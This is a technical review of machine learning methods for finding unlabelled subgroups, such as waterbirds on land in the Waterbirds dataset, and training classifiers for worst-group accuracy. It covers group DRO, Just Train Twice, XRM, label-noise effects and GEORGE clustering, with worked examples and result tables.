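# Finding hidden subgroups without labels and training for the worst of them: soft group assignment and its cost in average accuracy

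## High average accuracy and a failing group nobody labelled

Researchers use the Waterbirds image dataset to study a common failure of machine learning: a classifier can have very high average accuracy and still often be wrong on one small part of the data. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the dataset by pasting birds cut from one collection of photographs onto backgrounds from another. The water backgrounds show oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, count 4,795 training images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on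 water and 56 waterbirds on land.

A model could do well on these images without using the bird. If it answered "waterbird" whenever the background was water and "landbird" otherwise, it would get 4,555 of the 4,795 right, or 95%. It would get all 56 waterbirds on land wrong, but those errors would lower the average by only 1.2 percentage points. Real networks fall somewhere between using this shortcut and properly recognizing birds. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, and measured 97.3% average accuracy on test images but only 60.0% on its worst group.

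The background here is a *spurious feature*, one that agrees with the class label in most training examples but does not determine it. A *group* is a subset of the data on which accuracy is measured separately, often a class combined with an attribute, such as waterbirds on land. Groups are *majority groups* if the spurious feature agrees with the label and *minority groups* if it does not.

The makers of Waterbirds know which group each image belongs to because they pasted the images together. Ordinary datasets rarely include this information. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2022) describes a well-known chest X-ray model that was much worse at recognising a collapsed lung when the patient had no chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the diagnosis matters most for patients without one. The labels recorded only whether the lung had collapsed, which made patients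 without a drain a *hidden group*, one whose members are not labelled as such in the training data. A line of research now tries to infer such groups from the training data and then train the model to do better on the group where it performs worst.

### Three other benchmarks

Much of the evidence in this research comes from Waterbirds and three larger datasets. One of these, CelebA, contains photos of celebrity faces, 162,770 of them for training. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is gender. The training set has 71,629 dark-haired women, 66,874 dark-haired men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Unlike the correlation in Waterbirds, this one is lopsided. Only 2% of the men are blond, so knowing that someone is male nearly settles the answer. Knowing that someone is female helps very little, because three quarters of the women also have dark hair.

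MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the model has to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions often contain a negation word, so Sagawa and colleagues divided the pairs by answer and by whether the second sentence contains *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. This gives six groups over 206,175 training pairs. The smallest group is the 1,521 entailments with a negation word.

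CivilComments is a dataset for classifying online comments as toxic or non-toxic. The version in *WILDS* (2020), a suite of benchmarks for models used on different data than they were trained on, has 450,000 comments, of which 269,038 are for training. Its sixteen groups come from eight identities that a comment may mention (male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White), each split into toxic and non-toxic comments. The groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities. They do not take into account who wrote the comment.

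### Average loss and group loss

Accuracy on a single example is either 0 or 1, so it provides no useful gradient, and gradient-based training minimizes a loss instead. The *per-example loss* ℓ_i is the model's loss on example i before any averaging. For classifiers, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 90% and about 2.3 when it is 10%.

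*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is ordinary training. It looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss over all n training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) · Σ ℓ_i

The *group risk* R_g is the same average over only the n_g examples of group g. If every example belongs to exactly one group, the ERM objective is a weighted sum of group risks, with each group's share of the data as its weight:

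(1/n) · Σ ℓ_i = Σ over g of (n_g/n) · R_g

On Waterbirds, the group weights are 0.729 for landbirds on land, 0.220 for waterbirds on water, 0.038 for landbirds on water and 0.012 for waterbirds on land. Cutting the average loss on the 56 waterbirds on land by 1.0 therefore lowers the ERM objective by 0.012, the same as cutting the average loss on landbirds on land by 0.016. Gradient descent makes whichever reduction is easier, and the small group's low weight gives it little influence on training.

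Each of these two ways of averaging has a matching measure of accuracy. *Average accuracy* is accuracy over all examples, so it depends on each group's share of the test data. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest accuracy over the groups used for evaluation. The two measures can rank methods in opposite orders. In the CivilComments experiments in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021), ERM had the highest average accuracy of all the methods compared and the lowest worst-group accuracy.

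A model can fail on a group because the group has few training examples, but Sohoni and colleagues separate this imbalance from what they call inherent hardness, where members of a group resemble another class. A rare kind of malignant lesion that looks benign may stay difficult to classify however much weight it gets in training. Neither group labels nor a better objective can reduce worst-group error below the lowest level that any available model can reach. A change of objective can repair only the failures caused by imbalance.

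### Training for the worst group

*Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, is the standard method for data in which every training example has a group label. It replaces the average over groups by a maximum:

minimise over θ: the largest R_g(θ) over all groups g

The name comes from a wider family of methods that minimise the loss on the worst of a set of possible test distributions. In group DRO the set contains every possible mixture of the groups. The worst mixture always consists entirely of the group with the highest risk, because the loss of a mixture is a weighted average and no weighted average exceeds its largest term. A second way to write the objective uses this fact. It gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights non-negative and summing to one:

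minimise over θ, maximise over q: Σ over g of q_g · R_g(θ)

The training algorithm alternates between the two halves. Cairney-Leeming, Sanyal and Lampert (2026), in *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization*, give a recent statement of it in which every group's weight moves with that group's loss. Leaving out the noise that they add for privacy, one round goes as follows:

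1. Compute the average loss L_g of each group under the current model.
2. Multiply each weight q_g by exp(η · L_g), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Update the model by a gradient step on the weighted sum Σ q_g · L_g.

In an example with two groups, A has 95% of the data and a loss of 0.2, and B has 5% and a loss of 1.5. Both weights start at 0.5, and the step size is 0.5. A's weight is multiplied by exp(0.5 × 0.2) = 1.105 and B's by exp(0.5 × 1.5) = 2.117, giving 0.553 and 1.059. Dividing by their sum, 1.611, gives A a weight of 0.343 and B a weight of 0.657. The model then takes a step on the weighted loss, 0.343 × 0.2 + 0.657 × 1.5 = 1.054, and 93% of it comes from B. Under ERM the loss would be 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.265, with 28% from B. If the group losses stayed the same, a second round would raise B's weight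 to 0.79. Once B's loss drops below A's, the weights start to move back.

A step size of 0.5 makes the change easy to see. With 0.01, the same losses would move B's weight only from 0.5 to 0.503, and the weights would change gradually over many batches. This is deliberate, because an earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each iteration, and Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their gradual version adds less than 5% to the running time of ordinary training. They prove that it converges for convex losses, but the support for using it with neural networks, whose losses are non-convex, is experimental.

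A simpler remedy is to fix the weights in advance by drawing from each group equally often. Sagawa and colleagues tuned this method and group DRO over the same range of penalties and stopping times. Equal sampling reached worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. Those gaps are modest relative to standard deviations of one to three points. The gap was larger on MultiNLI, where equal sampling reached 64.8%, group DRO 77.7% and ERM 66.4%. Weights that depend only on group size cannot account for some groups being easier to fit than others of the same size.

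### Why large networks need regularisation

Group DRO can fail to help if the network is large enough to fit every training example. Once it has done so, the loss on every example is close to zero, and so is the risk for every group, including the worst. A model that minimises the average loss then also minimises the worst-group loss. In the loop above, exp(η × 0) equals 1, so the group weights stop changing. The network classifies the small group's training images correctly but fails to generalise to many new ones.

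Sagawa and colleagues tested two ways of keeping a network from fitting all of its training data. The first was a much stronger L2 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They raised λ from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The second was early stopping. They trained for one pass through the data instead of 300 on Waterbirds and 50 on CelebA, and they trained BERT, their text network for MultiNLI, for three passes instead of twenty. The table gives the worst-group accuracies, in per cent, that they measured on training and test data.

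| Training | Dataset | ERM, training data | ERM, test data | Group DRO, training data | Group DRO, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 penalty | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
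| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With standard training, group DRO gains nothing on CelebA and almost nothing on MultiNLI. It gains 17 points on Waterbirds, but the result is still well below those of the regularised runs. With either form of regularisation, the network can no longer fit every training example. ERM then sacrifices accuracy on the small group, since this reduces average accuracy least. Regularisation alone therefore makes worst-group accuracy worse, and on Waterbirds it drops from 60.0% to 21.3% under the strong penalty. Group DRO keeps the small group's training accuracy high, and most of that accuracy carries over to new images because regularisation has narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. Which form of regularisation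 works seems to depend on the network, since a stronger L2 penalty didn't help BERT and only early stopping did.

Models still generalise less well on small groups than on large ones. In the Waterbirds run with the strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where C is a tuned constant. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the extra term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so the small group has the highest adjusted loss for longer. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

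In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues chose the stopping time, the penalty and C by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for that set too. They built the Waterbirds validation set with an even split of backgrounds within each class, and they warn that tuning would be harder and noisier on a validation set as skewed as the training data.

### What "without group labels" can mean

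Group DRO thus uses group labels twice, once to train and once to choose settings. Many methods described as working without group labels drop only the first use. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains one model, then trains a second with extra weight on the first one's mistakes. It needs no group labels on its training data, but its published results rely on group labels on the validation set. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, point out that people consider JTT group-agnostic even though it depends on group annotations for tuning, early stopping and choosing the final model. Other methods also use the validation set's group labels for training. Deep feature reweighting, for instance, refits the last layer of a network on a validation set with equal numbers from each group. When two methods "without group labels" are compared,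 one may therefore have used more group information than the other.

A developer may instead have *a named attribute without labels*. They may know, for example, that backgrounds are a problem but have no record of which image has which background. Sometimes a rule can supply the labels, as the search for four negation words does in MultiNLI, but no such rule exists for photographs. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, handle this case with PG-DRO, which trains a second classifier on a small labelled set to predict the attribute, then applies it to the rest of the training data. On CelebA this worked with 988 labelled images, a small fraction of the 162,770 in the training set. The method still assumes that somebody has already named the right attribute.

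In tabular data such as hospital records, sensitive attributes such as age and sex may already be among the inputs, but we don't know which combination of them the model fails on. One option is to run group DRO over every combination. Sagawa and colleagues tried something close to this on CelebA, withholding the gender label and supplying five other annotated attributes. One was wearing lipstick, which is related to gender, and the other four were distractors such as eyeglasses and smiling. Crossed with hair colour, these gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO was given gender and 37.8% for ERM. Group DRO can evidently tolerate a good deal of irrelevant detail in its groups, at least when one of the attributes is a fair proxy for the missing one.

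Finally, the developer may have only the class labels. GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, handles this case by clustering the examples in each class by a first model's internal features. It uses the clusters as groups both for training and for deciding when to stop. The researchers use true group labels only to score the finished model.

Running group DRO on an incomplete list of groups may not protect the groups left out. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that any population that divides into two or more groups contains at least one group whose omission has one of two consequences. Either the ERM model already minimises the worst loss over the remaining groups, so group DRO need not improve on it, or group DRO could return a model with a higher loss on the omitted group than the ERM model has. This does not hold for every omitted group, but it means that an incomplete list can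 leave a hidden group worse off than ordinary training would.

A method without group labels has to infer the groups, and it can assign examples to them in two ways. *Hard assignment* places each example in exactly one inferred group. *Soft assignment* gives each example i a probability P_ig of belonging to each inferred group g, with the probabilities for each example summing to one. The choice might matter for some Waterbirds images, such as those Ghosal and Li print, whose backgrounds contain both land and water. Soft assignment can record such a background as 0.6 water and 0.4 land instead of forcing a choice between them.

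## Using per-example loss to find the hidden group

Most methods that infer groups first train a *reference model*, usually with ERM, and use its loss on each training example as evidence about that example's group. Suppose the reference model classifies birds by their backgrounds. Its loss will be low for a waterbird on water and high for a waterbird on land, so a high loss gives some evidence, without any background labels, that an image belongs to a minority group.

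### Why minority examples have high losses

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, studied when this happens. They coloured the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset so that each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images, and tested on images where digit and colour were unrelated. A network trained to identify the digit reached 50.3% accuracy, compared with 96.4% for one trained on unbiased images. A network trained to identify the colour reached 99.97%, compared with 100%. Colour is easier to learn than shape, and the correlated feature greatly reduced accuracy only when it was easier to learn than the feature the task required.

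The losses during training followed the same pattern. When the task was to name the digit, the loss on images with the usual colour quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on the exceptions rose at first and began to fall only once the loss on the other images was near zero. When the task was to name the colour, both kinds of image had nearly the same loss throughout. Loss therefore separates the groups for part of training, provided the spurious feature is easier to learn than the intended one.

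### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, turned this observation into a short recipe:

1. Train a reference model by ERM for T epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.
2. Collect the *error set*, the training examples that the reference model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set that contains each example in the error set λ times and every other example once.
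4. Train a final model by ERM on the new set.

On Waterbirds, the search over settings chose T = 60 and λ = 100. The reported figures imply an error set of about 260 images, including 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land. Repeated 100 times, these images make up about 85% of the final model's training data. Waterbirds on land rise from 1.2% to about 16% of the training data.

The table gives the recall and precision of the error set for the group with the lowest test accuracy under ERM. Recall is the share of that group's training examples that the error set contains, and precision is the share of the error set that comes from that group. All figures are percentages measured by Liu and colleagues.

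| Dataset | Share of training data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2 | 87.5 | 19.1 |
| CelebA | 0.9 | 94.7 | 9.4 |
| MultiNLI | 1.0 | 67.1 | 2.2 |
| CivilComments | 0.9 | 96.9 | 7.8 |

The error set usually contains most of the worst group, but most of its examples belong to other groups. On MultiNLI, the worst group is only about twice as common in the error set as in the training data, so being in the error set is weak evidence that any single example belongs to the worst group.

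Some of the other examples are useful anyway. More than half of the Waterbirds error set consists of waterbirds on water, a majority group. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because waterbirds of any kind make up only 23% of the training images. When they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the method's benefit seems to come from correcting the imbalance between classes. Replacing every image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the number of images from each group mattered much more than which images they were.

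Keeping the error set fixed also matters. In a variant of the method, Liu and colleagues recomputed it from the final model's errors at regular intervals. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.6% with an update every 50 epochs and 77.1% with one every 10. As the final model improves on the minority groups, examples from those groups leave the error set and others replace them. This may be why CVaR, which reselects the highest-loss examples at every step, did worse than Just Train Twice in the same study.

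### Learning from Failure

The method that Nam and colleagues built on their observation trains two networks side by side. One is deliberately biased, and its losses set the weights for the other. To make the biased network rely on the easy feature, they replace the usual loss, −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class, with the generalised cross-entropy:

(1 − p^q) / q

The gradient of generalized cross-entropy is the usual cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. With q = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.95 when p is 0.9 and 0.32 when p is 0.1. The network therefore keeps learning from examples that fit its current rule and learns less from the exceptions.

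The second network trains with the usual loss, but each example has the weight

W = loss of the biased network / (loss of the biased network + loss of the second network)

If the biased network gives a waterbird on land a 10% probability of being a waterbird and the second network gives it 50%, the losses are 2.30 and 0.69, so the image's weight is 0.77. For a waterbird on water, to which the networks give 99% and 80%, the losses are 0.01 and 0.22 and the weight is 0.04. If the second network improves to 90% on the waterbird on land, that image's weight rises to 0.96. The emphasis on it does not fade as the second network learns, which avoids the problem with a constantly recomputed error set. W runs from 0 to 1, but it is only a training weight and does not divide the examples among groups or give the probability that an example belongs to one.

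The method needed the deliberate bias. On the coloured digits, the second network reached 74.0% accuracy on unbiased test images. When an ordinary ERM network replaced the biased one, accuracy fell to 49.9%, about the same as with ERM alone. An ordinary network learns some of the digit shapes as well as the colours, so its losses on the exceptions are less distinctive.

### When the model has memorised the training data

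The memorisation that can make group DRO fail also removes this signal. Once a network fits every training example, its error set is empty and its losses no longer show which group an example belongs to. Just Train Twice avoids this by stopping early, but it is hard to know when to stop. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was high for T between 40 and 60 epochs and dropped on either side. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which earlier ways of finding groups reach 79% with exact stopping and 68% without it. Researchers usually choose the stopping point using group labels on a validation set.

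A more dependable fix is to measure each example's loss with a model that never trained on it. *AGRO* (Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues, 2022) does this with K-fold cross-validation. It divides the training data into K parts, trains one model for each part on all the other parts, and records that model's predictions on the part left out. Memorisation therefore cannot influence the predictions, but the method requires K training runs. MARLA (Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) needs only one. It trains the reference model on 80% of the data and gives each example in the remaining 20% a score u = 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(γu), where γ is a tuned constant. Scores cannot exceed 1, so no example can weigh more than e^γ times as much as another. Using −log p as the score would remove this limit, because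 −log p is unbounded. MARLA uses the weights to find the directions in the network's internal features along which badly classified examples vary most, and corrects the classifier's output only along those directions.

Held-out predictions solve the problem of memorisation but leave another. On Waterbirds, Pezeshki and colleagues expect an ordinary held-out network to get roughly half of the minority examples right, which would scatter them across both inferred groups. Their method, XRM (cross-risk minimisation), therefore makes its two networks more biased as they train:

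1. Assign each training example at random to one of the two networks, which trains on it while the other does not.
2. During training, take the held-out prediction for each example, which comes from the network that does not train on it.
3. If this prediction differs from the label, replace the label with the predicted class, with a probability that grows with the prediction's confidence. With two classes the probability is 2p − 1, where p is the confidence, so it is 0.8 at 90% and zero at 50%.
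4. After training, mark every example whose original label either network gets wrong. Within each class, the marked examples form one group and the unmarked ones another.

If one network confidently mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the other network will probably train on that image with the label "landbird", which strengthens its own reliance on backgrounds. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an echo chamber. On Waterbirds, the label changes happened almost exclusively in the two minority groups and settled down as training went on, so the method didn't need an exact stopping time. When the researchers removed held-out predictions and label changes in turn, both proved essential. Group DRO did about as well on Waterbirds with the resulting groups as with human labels. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, also from 2023, strengthens the first model's bias too,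 by giving each training example its own trainable variable. It then continues training the same model instead of starting a second one.

*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for a signal that remains after the network has memorised its training data. The idea is that a network fits the majority with one shared rule but fits each minority example individually, and that individual fits break more easily. Kumar blurs every training image and checks whether the fully trained network changes its prediction. On Waterbirds, the prediction changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for only 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Of the 462 images whose predictions changed, 169 were from minority groups. These results come from one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not vary the amount of blur. Blurring preserves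 coarse structure and colour, which are the main cues for a lake or a forest, so the test might work less well if the spurious feature were a fine detail.

### The minority share of an error set

Garg and colleagues' method sorts examples into a tree of easy and hard branches. They also derive the share of a reference model's error set that comes from minority groups. In a dataset with two classes, ρ is the share of majority examples. They assume that the model predicts the class the spurious feature points to, except for a fraction ε of the examples in every group.

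On a majority example the spurious feature points to the correct class, so the model errs at the rate ε. These errors make up ερ of the whole dataset. On a minority example the feature points to the wrong class, so the model errs at the rate 1 − ε, and these errors make up (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) of the dataset. Dividing the minority errors by all errors gives

minority share = (1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

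With 10,000 examples and ρ = 0.95, as in Waterbirds, there are 9,500 majority examples and 500 minority ones. At ε = 0.02, the model misclassifies 190 majority examples and 490 minority ones, so the minority makes up 490/680, or 72%, of the errors. At ε = 0.10, it misclassifies 950 and 450, and the minority share falls to 32%. The error set still contains 90% of the minority, but majority examples now outnumber them about two to one, because even a low error rate on such a large group produces many errors.

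A rarer group is harder to isolate for the same reason. With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the minority makes up only 33% of the errors. It is still over-represented among them whenever ε is below one half, so the error set remains informative about groups even when it is not a clean sample of one.

Real reference models do not fit the assumption of a single ε. The figures that Liu and colleagues report for Waterbirds imply that minority images made up about 45% of the reference model's errors, and that the model misclassified about 3% of majority images and only about half of the minority ones. After 60 epochs it was evidently using the birds as well as the backgrounds. Its errors on majority images fell almost entirely on waterbirds, the rarer class, and a formula with one error rate for every group cannot represent this unevenness.

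Two papers from 2026 propose cleaner ways to select examples. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show that common measures of an example's difficulty depend largely on its spurious features, so an image with an easy background can be scored as easy even when the bird is hard to recognise. They score these two sources of difficulty separately and use the scores to choose as little as 10% of the training data for ordinary ERM. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) addresses candidate sets that contain most of the minority but also many unrelated examples. Its method, CHORD, compares several views of the same training examples and uses their agreement to remove the unrelated ones.

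### Mislabelled examples and outliers

Wrong class labels are a more serious source of dilution. If a landbird on land is labeled "waterbird", a model that relies on backgrounds will confidently predict "landbird" and have a high loss. It will do the same for a real waterbird on land, so loss alone cannot distinguish the two images.

The effect is large even when few labels are wrong. If 5% of the labels in the same 10,000 examples are flipped at random, with ε = 0.02 and the reference model's predictions unchanged, those predictions still differ from the labels of about 466 minority examples. They also differ from the labels of about 466 of the 475 majority examples that are now mislabelled, and of about 180 correctly labelled majority examples that the model already got wrong. The minority share of the error set falls from 72% to about 42%. With 10% of the labels flipped, it would be about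 29%. When the rate of wrong labels equals the minority's share of the data, as in the 5% case, the error set contains about as many mislabelled majority examples as minority ones.

Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, found that 10% label noise was enough to impair methods based on high loss on Waterbirds and CelebA. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, flipped up to 30% of the training labels. They tested AFR, which reweights examples by their loss and retrains only a network's last layer. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.3% to 58.7% at 10% noise and 52.9% at 30%. Group DRO fell from 90.6% to 72.9% and then 52.2%. Group DRO had group labels for training, so mislabeled examples in an error set cannot explain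 its decline. Any objective that concentrates on high losses will also concentrate on mislabeled examples, even when the groups are known.

Training the reference model with a loss that tolerates wrong labels does not solve the problem, as *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024) explains. A model that has learned the correct class will predict that class despite the wrong label, so the mislabelled example still enters the error set. In the paper's experiment, the error set captured the true minority at every noise level, but mislabelled majority examples outnumbered them as noise increased. The paper instead corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours before looking for errors.

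Correcting labels from neighbours works only if most of the neighbours' labels are right. Jo and colleagues tested KNN-RAD, a method that does this, on Waterbirds with label noise only in the minority groups. Its worst-group accuracy fell from 88.1% when 10% of minority labels were wrong to 7.5% when 60% were. Their alternative, POTER, compares the features of each training image with those of validation images from the minority groups of the same class, and gives more weight to images that match. It does not use the loss to select examples. Its worst-group accuracy was 78.3% in the 60% test, and 85.3% with 30% noise across all groups. POTER needs a validation set with correct class and group labels.

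Oh and colleagues replace the loss with the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its predicted probabilities. Entropy does not depend on the recorded label, so a typical landbird on land gets a confident prediction and low entropy even if it is mislabeled. In a simplified linear setting, they prove that wrong labels are more common among high-loss examples than in the data as a whole, but not among the most uncertain examples. However, a biased network may be confidently wrong about a waterbird on land, which would give that image low entropy too. Their reference model therefore needs a noise-tolerant loss, a penalty on overconfidence and a Bayesian network, which estimates the uncertainty in its own parameters.

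DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimization, handles outliers more directly, by ignoring the very highest losses. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) began by showing that outliers harmed robust training. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, two robust objectives that need no group labels were unstable and less accurate than ERM. The researchers repeatedly removed the 200 training examples with the highest loss and retrained, until 1,000 of the 5,049 examples were gone. Both objectives then became stable and accurate. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made them unstable again but barely affected ERM.

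In each batch, DORO discards a fixed fraction of the examples, those with the highest losses, and applies the robust objective to the rest. With CVaR as the objective, this raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 66.4% to 72.2%. With the other objective, which uses a smoother weighting, it changed from 67.8% to 68.3%, well within the uncertainty. Discarding about 0.5% worked best, and larger fractions eventually lowered both average and worst-group accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the smallest CelebA group in these experiments was only about 0.8% of the data, and a filter that discards 1% of the examples could remove it entirely if its members had the highest losses. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's algorithm has no proof of convergence, and that its filtering can fail even on the simple problem of estimating a mean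 from contaminated data.

### Two worlds with the same data

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that inputs and class labels alone cannot determine which features are spurious. Better filters, cleaner labels or more data would not remove this limit. Their example uses a digit's shape, its colour and a label with two values. Half the data come from each of two environments, such as two hospitals or two years, but nobody has recorded which environment each example came from.

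In one world the label depends on shape and matches it 75% of the time. Colour is spurious, and matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the other world the label depends on colour and matches it 85% of the time. Shape is now spurious, with matches of 80% and 70%. Once somebody has pooled the environments, both worlds have a 75% match for shape and an 85% match for colour. The combinations agree too:

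| Features that match the label | Share of the data in either world |
|---|---|
| Shape and colour | 63.75% |
| Colour only | 21.25% |
| Shape only | 11.25% |
| Neither | 3.75% |

An algorithm that has only the pooled data must treat both worlds alike. If it ignores colour, it will do well in the first and badly in the second. Lin and colleagues show that other data with a spurious feature also have an alternative explanation in which different features are spurious.

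Experiments with coloured digits support this. Pezeshki and colleagues built both worlds and tested on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. When shape was the feature to rely on, XRM followed by group DRO reached 71% accuracy and ERM reached 37%. When it was colour, the same procedure reached 57% and ERM reached 85%. Lin and colleagues found a larger drop for EIIL, which also infers environments from a biased model. EIIL scored 67.2% in the shape world and 17.8% in the colour world, while a method given the true environment labels scored 66.4% and 84.7%.

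Lin and colleagues propose to take the missing information from an additional variable, such as the time or place of each observation, and derive conditions under which this is enough to identify the right features. Methods based on loss instead assume that a network learns the spurious feature first and most easily, and that the correctly labelled examples that contradict this feature are the ones that need protection. This is reasonable for Waterbirds, where the task is to recognise birds but forests and lakes are easier to tell apart. Nam and colleagues describe the human knowledge their method needs as a yes-or-no answer to whether the bias in the dataset behaves this way. That answer has to come from someone who knows what the classifier is for, because it can't be found in the training data.

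## Hard assignment of each example to one group

An error set divides the training data in two. Group DRO needs groups within each class, so that it can give waterbirds on land more weight without doing the same for every waterbird. The simplest way to get them is to split each class by whether the reference model classified the example correctly. On Waterbirds this gives four groups, since landbirds and waterbirds are each split into correctly classified and misclassified examples.

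In *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025) make the reference model more dependent on the background, then form their groups this way. They start from CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and remove from each image's features the directions that correspond to the class names. A linear classifier trained on the remainder has to rely on other cues. On Waterbirds, its error set contained 80% of the worst group, and 44% of the set came from that group. With the same network, the error set of Just Train Twice contained 79% of the worst group, but only 24% of the set came from that group.

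### Clustering the reference model's features

Examples can also be grouped by how a network represents them. GEORGE, the method of Sohoni and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Train a reference model by ERM on the class labels.
2. Take each example's activations in the network's last hidden layer and reduce them to one or two dimensions.
3. Within each class, fit between 2 and 10 clusters and keep the number with the best silhouette score. This score is high when examples lie much closer to their own cluster than to the next one.
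4. Split each cluster into five, and keep any piece that scores better than it did as part of the whole and is not too small. GEORGE skips this step for one-dimensional features.
5. Train a new model by group DRO, with the clusters as groups.

The fourth step is there because standard clustering often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and these were frequently the rare groups with low accuracy.

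The method assumes that each example has several hidden attributes, such as species and background. For each combination of attributes, a vector of underlying features V follows a Gaussian distribution. A fixed function turns V into the image, and the class label depends on only some of the attributes. Each combination of attributes is a group, so the groups form overlapping Gaussian clusters in the space of V, which a clustering algorithm might recover.

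Groups should also be somewhat separated even if they are not Gaussian, because a classifier's output depends only on its features. If two groups in a class had identical feature distributions, the classifier would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the distributions differ, and a larger gap means that the groups are easier to separate.

Sohoni and colleagues prove that GEORGE can match group DRO with true group labels under four conditions:

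- Each group has its own distinct Gaussian distribution.
- The features V are available.
- The loss and the model are Lipschitz, which limits how abruptly they can change, and the model's parameters are bounded.
- Training uses the probability that an example belongs to each group.

The worst-group loss then approaches the best achievable value at a rate of about 1/√n, as it would with true labels, so four times as much data roughly halves the remaining gap. The version of GEORGE in the paper's experiments fails the last condition because it puts each image in a single cluster. The second condition is also hard to meet, because a trained network's features are only a substitute for V. On one digit dataset, a convolutional network separated the hidden groups well, but a fully connected one did not.

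GEORGE is one of the older methods of this kind, and many of its clusters were far from clean. The table shows the percentage score for how well its best-matching cluster recovered each group. U-MNIST is a digit dataset with 95% of the 8s missing, and the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The figures for the digit 8 hold for 80% of runs, and the others hold for all runs.

| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
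|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5 | 19 | 91 |
| Landbirds on water | 5 | 33 | 93 |
| Digit 8 in U-MNIST | 1.2 | 54 | 74 |
| Blond men in CelebA | 6 | 14 | 88 |
| Blond men, with pretrained features | 6 | 93 | 68 |

Low precision dilutes a group's loss but doesn't necessarily hide it. Suppose waterbirds on land have an average loss of 2.0 and other images 0.1. A cluster of both has an average loss of 0.46 at 19% precision. That is still more than four times the loss of a cluster with no waterbirds on land, so group DRO would raise the mixed cluster's weight.

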